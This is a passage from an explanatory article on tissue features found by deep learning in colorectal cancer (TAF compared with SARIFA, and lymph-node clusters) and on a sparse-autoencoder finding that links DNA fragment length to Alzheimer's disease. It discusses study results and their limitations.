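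Of the 63 patients with widespread TAF, 25 (40%) died within two years, compared with 32 of the other 195 (16%). Widespread TAF still predicted both kinds of death after the researchers also adjusted for age, sex, tumour grade and several other measures.

The last row, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main comparison, is less convincing because it fell just short of significance for deaths from the cancer, of which there were only 36. The researchers describe the risk as depending on the quantity of TAF, but the results in the table look more like a threshold effect, with no sign of extra risk until TAF is widespread, though the two smaller groups are too small to rule out a gradual increase.

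The study was limited to one hospital and two pathologists, and included little information about the tumours' mutations. Even so, it went further than the chess experiment, because the pathologists learned a feature from a machine's examples, applied it without the machine's help to patients from another country, and predicted an outcome that did not depend on the machine.

### The same sign, found by eye

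Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, noticed a sign similar to TAF under the microscope. They called it SARIFA, for "Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas", and published a study of it in colon cancer in 2021, the same year as the TAF paper. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if, at its advancing edge, at least one tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells directly touches fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between.

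The two teams later worked together to compare the signs. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) checked the published patches from the original TAF study for direct contact between tumour and fat.

| Patches | Number | With direct contact |
|---|---|---|
| TAF, closest to the cluster's centre | 25 | 25 (100%) |
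| TAF, chosen at random as teaching examples | 25 | 16 (64%) |
| TAF, from the practice round | 25 | 13 (52%) |
| TAF, from the recognition test | 100 | 63 (63%) |
| Not TAF | 125 | 0 (0%) |

Every patch with direct contact between tumour and fat belonged to the TAF cluster, but a third of the TAF patches had none. Some had inflammation or scar-like tissue between the tumour and the fat, and others showed only mucus from the tumour beside the fat. A few contained no tumour next to the fat, only inflammatory cells or small clumps of nerve cells that resembled cancer.

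The first row shows that typical examples can mislead. The pathologists who first described cluster 72 saw only patches near its centre, where all the published examples show direct contact. The cluster as a whole was much looser. Teaching may have narrowed the feature again, since nine of the ten example images published with the Italian study show direct contact. That study tested whether the pathologists' version of TAF was associated with survival, and their version may have been closer to SARIFA than cluster 72 was.

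Reitsam and colleagues also asked which version is linked to patient survival. They reviewed 138 SARIFA-negative tumours from a public American collection and found TAF in 45 of them. Survival was not significantly shorter in these 45 patients than in the other 93, which suggests that direct contact accounts for most of the risk. But the evidence is weak, because the groups were small and overall survival was slightly worse with TAF (*p* = 0.22).

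This could explain why only widespread TAF was dangerous in the Italian study, whereas a single spot of contact makes a tumour SARIFA-positive. If about a third of TAF patches have no direct contact, any one patch may well lack it, but a tumour with many patches almost certainly has contact somewhere. Pathologists could test this by scoring both signs on the same slides.

It is less clear why contact with fat should be dangerous. Two genes for handling fat, *FABP4* and *CD36*, were more active in tumours with TAF, and Reitsam and colleagues suggest that the cancer may be feeding on fat or changing the immune response. But the samples contained a mixture of cells. The gene for adiponectin, a hormone that fat cells make, was more active in SARIFA-positive tumours than in those with TAF alone, so the samples may simply have included more fat.

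### Evidence from nearly 6,000 patients

Later research has focused on SARIFA. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026) combined the results in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*. They included only hazard ratios that the original studies had adjusted for other risk factors.

| Outcome | Groups of patients | Patients | Combined hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
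| Death from the cancer | 7 | 5,932 | 1.77 (1.55–2.01) |
| Death from any cause | 5 | 4,545 | 1.53 (1.39–1.68) |

The results were consistent across Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and the United States. Pathologists agreed well on the sign, with kappas between 0.77 and 0.92.

All the studies were retrospective. Researchers used stored tissue from patients who had already been treated, so they could not control who received chemotherapy. Studies that found nothing may have gone unpublished, and there were too few studies to test for this. Reitsam was also a lead author of three of the six studies that supplied the figures. Reitsam and colleagues call for prospective studies, in which researchers would avoid some of these problems by fixing the scoring rules first and then following new patients.

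Doctors also need to know whether the sign should change a patient's treatment. In the Dutch data, SARIFA-positive patients lived longer if they had chemotherapy after surgery, while other patients gained little or nothing. However, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

These figures support the part of TAF that overlaps with SARIFA, but they do not apply directly to TAF because the meta-analysis pooled no studies of it. In their 2024 comparison, Reitsam and colleagues wrote that they knew of no tissue marker first discovered by deep learning that had entered routine practice.

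### How unfamiliar was it?

The independent discovery of SARIFA strengthens TAF's construct validity. The two teams used different methods and different patients, which is good evidence that TAF is not just an artifact of one network or one clustering. The discovery is also strong evidence that TAF was never beyond human understanding, because people found nearly the same sign by looking at slides without a network.

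Pathologists had no name for TAF, but they could describe it in a phrase because they already had words for tumour cells, fat cells and the distance between them. Few suspected how closely it was linked to survival. This was a useful discovery, though a more modest one than finding a concept that people can learn only from examples.

The human version, SARIFA, is also more precise, because it has a rule that a pathologist can apply to individual cells, whereas nobody has defined how close tumour and fat must be to count as TAF. Reitsam and colleagues suggest that people notice details as small as single cells, while a patch combines information from several hundred. The 2026 meta-analysis proposes a clearer name for SARIFA, "tumour–adipocyte contact". Thurstone thought researchers should revise the names of factors in the same way as they learned more.

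TAF was a familiar feature, but it attracted attention partly because it was easy to see, so it doesn't show that everything the network had learned was familiar. The pathologists formally described only ten clusters. The other 190 accounted for another 16 to 19 percentage points of the variance in risk scores, and 20 to 27% of the variance remained unexplained by any cluster. If the network used a pattern with no obvious appearance, it would most likely be among those 190 clusters or behind the unexplained variance.

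### Clusters that resist definition

Krogue, Azizi and colleagues (2023) used a similar method in *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* to predict whether a colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. They again sorted patches into 200 clusters, but selected the five that added the most to six measures doctors already use. Clusters selected without accounting for those measures added nothing for patients at another hospital. Controlling for known measures is therefore a sensible way to search for something new, because it keeps the method from choosing clusters that repeat them.

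At the other hospital, the five clusters raised the AUC slightly, from 0.716 to 0.740, and the confidence interval for the gain just included zero. The cluster most strongly linked to spread contained mostly fat and inflammatory cells, with occasional tumour cells. This cluster resembles TAF, but only 11 of the 35 published patches showed direct contact.

Krogue and colleagues warn that a cluster may contain such varied tissue that no precise definition fits all its patches. Such a cluster could predict an outcome without being a single concept. K-means assigns every patch to a cluster, so a cluster can include patches that only slightly resemble its centre. If pathologists cannot define a cluster, they could divide it into smaller groups and check which of them predict the outcome in new patients. The comparison with SARIFA similarly separated TAF patches with direct contact from the rest.

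An early version of the study's network performed suspiciously well, and the researchers discovered that it gave lower risks to slides scanned before a certain date. Laboratory staff had first scanned the slides of most patients without lymph node spread, so the scan date helped predict spread. The researchers checked the scanner's settings, its records and the images but could not find what had changed, and they had to exclude the earlier scans from the data used to develop the model.

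The network had detected a real difference that specialists could not see or describe, even when they knew which slides to compare. This pattern was much harder to name than TAF, but it came from the scanning process and not the cancer. A pattern that nobody can recognise may therefore be a reason to check the data collection before looking for new biology.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

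In January 2026, Goodfire and the biology company Prima Mente reported a discovery that began with a sparse autoencoder. They studied Pleiades, Prima Mente's model of DNA and methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. Prima Mente had trained a classifier on Pleiades' activations to detect Alzheimer's disease from the short pieces of DNA that dying cells release into the blood.

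Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the researchers decomposed the last layer of Pleiades and used gradient attribution to find the features that mattered most to the classifier. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length. This surprised the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

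They then tested the idea without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidates. Using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, they kept the 11 candidates that were most consistently useful and combined them in a logistic regression. With so many candidates and so few people, some would look useful by chance, so the important test was on 25 people from a separate study.

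The results are given as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the same measure as the AUC in earlier sections. The curve shows how many patients a test detects, and how many healthy people it wrongly flags, as its threshold changes. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, for example, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the test scored the patient higher in about 122 of them.

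| Measures used by the classifier | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The classifier based on fragment length probably does better than guessing, but its interval ranges from barely useful to excellent performance. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap widely, so 25 people are too few to show that length works better.

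The researchers tested the final classifier on a Parkinson's disease dataset, where its AUROC was 0.51. They take this as a sign that it detects Alzheimer's specifically rather than brain disease in general. The result could also mean that the classifier doesn't work well on data collected elsewhere. Testing it on Alzheimer's patients and Parkinson's patients from the same study would help separate these explanations.

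Fragment length is a familiar, easily measured quantity that other researchers already use to look for cancer. Researchers studying Pleiades trained probes and found that the model's activations contained information about both length and methylation. The sparse autoencoder's contribution was to show which of these the disease classifier relied on. The discovery is therefore a possible new association between a known quantity and a disease, like the link between surprise and clicks on headlines.

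"Fragment length" may also be only the nearest familiar label for the nine features, which responded to length in different ways. Researchers could compare fragments of exactly the same length and check whether the features' strengths still help predict Alzheimer's. If they did, the features would contain information the label leaves out.

Goodfire calls the work an early proof of concept with two main limits. The sample was small and came from a narrow population. The analysis also shows what drives the model's predictions but not why, so fragment length might reflect the disease or how the samples were collected. For example, fragments might differ in length if one group's blood was kept longer in the laboratory. The researchers reduced this risk by ranking the regions within each person, which removes any difference that affects all regions equally but not one that affects only some.

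Goodfire said in January that validation in larger groups was under way. As of December 2026, neither company appears to have published the results. The trade magazine GEN reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 UK sites. It also reports that the model detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with a success rate of 89%, or 97% when combined with protein markers. Those figures are for the full model, so they are not evidence that the simple classifier works.

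A test based on fragment length would also have to compete with existing blood tests for Alzheimer's. According to Psychiatric News' *FDA Clears Two New Blood Tests to Detect Alzheimer’s in Adults* (2026), American regulators cleared the first two in 2025 and two more in August 2026. Even if the association holds up in a larger study, researchers would have to show that doctors can learn something from fragment length that they can't learn from those tests.
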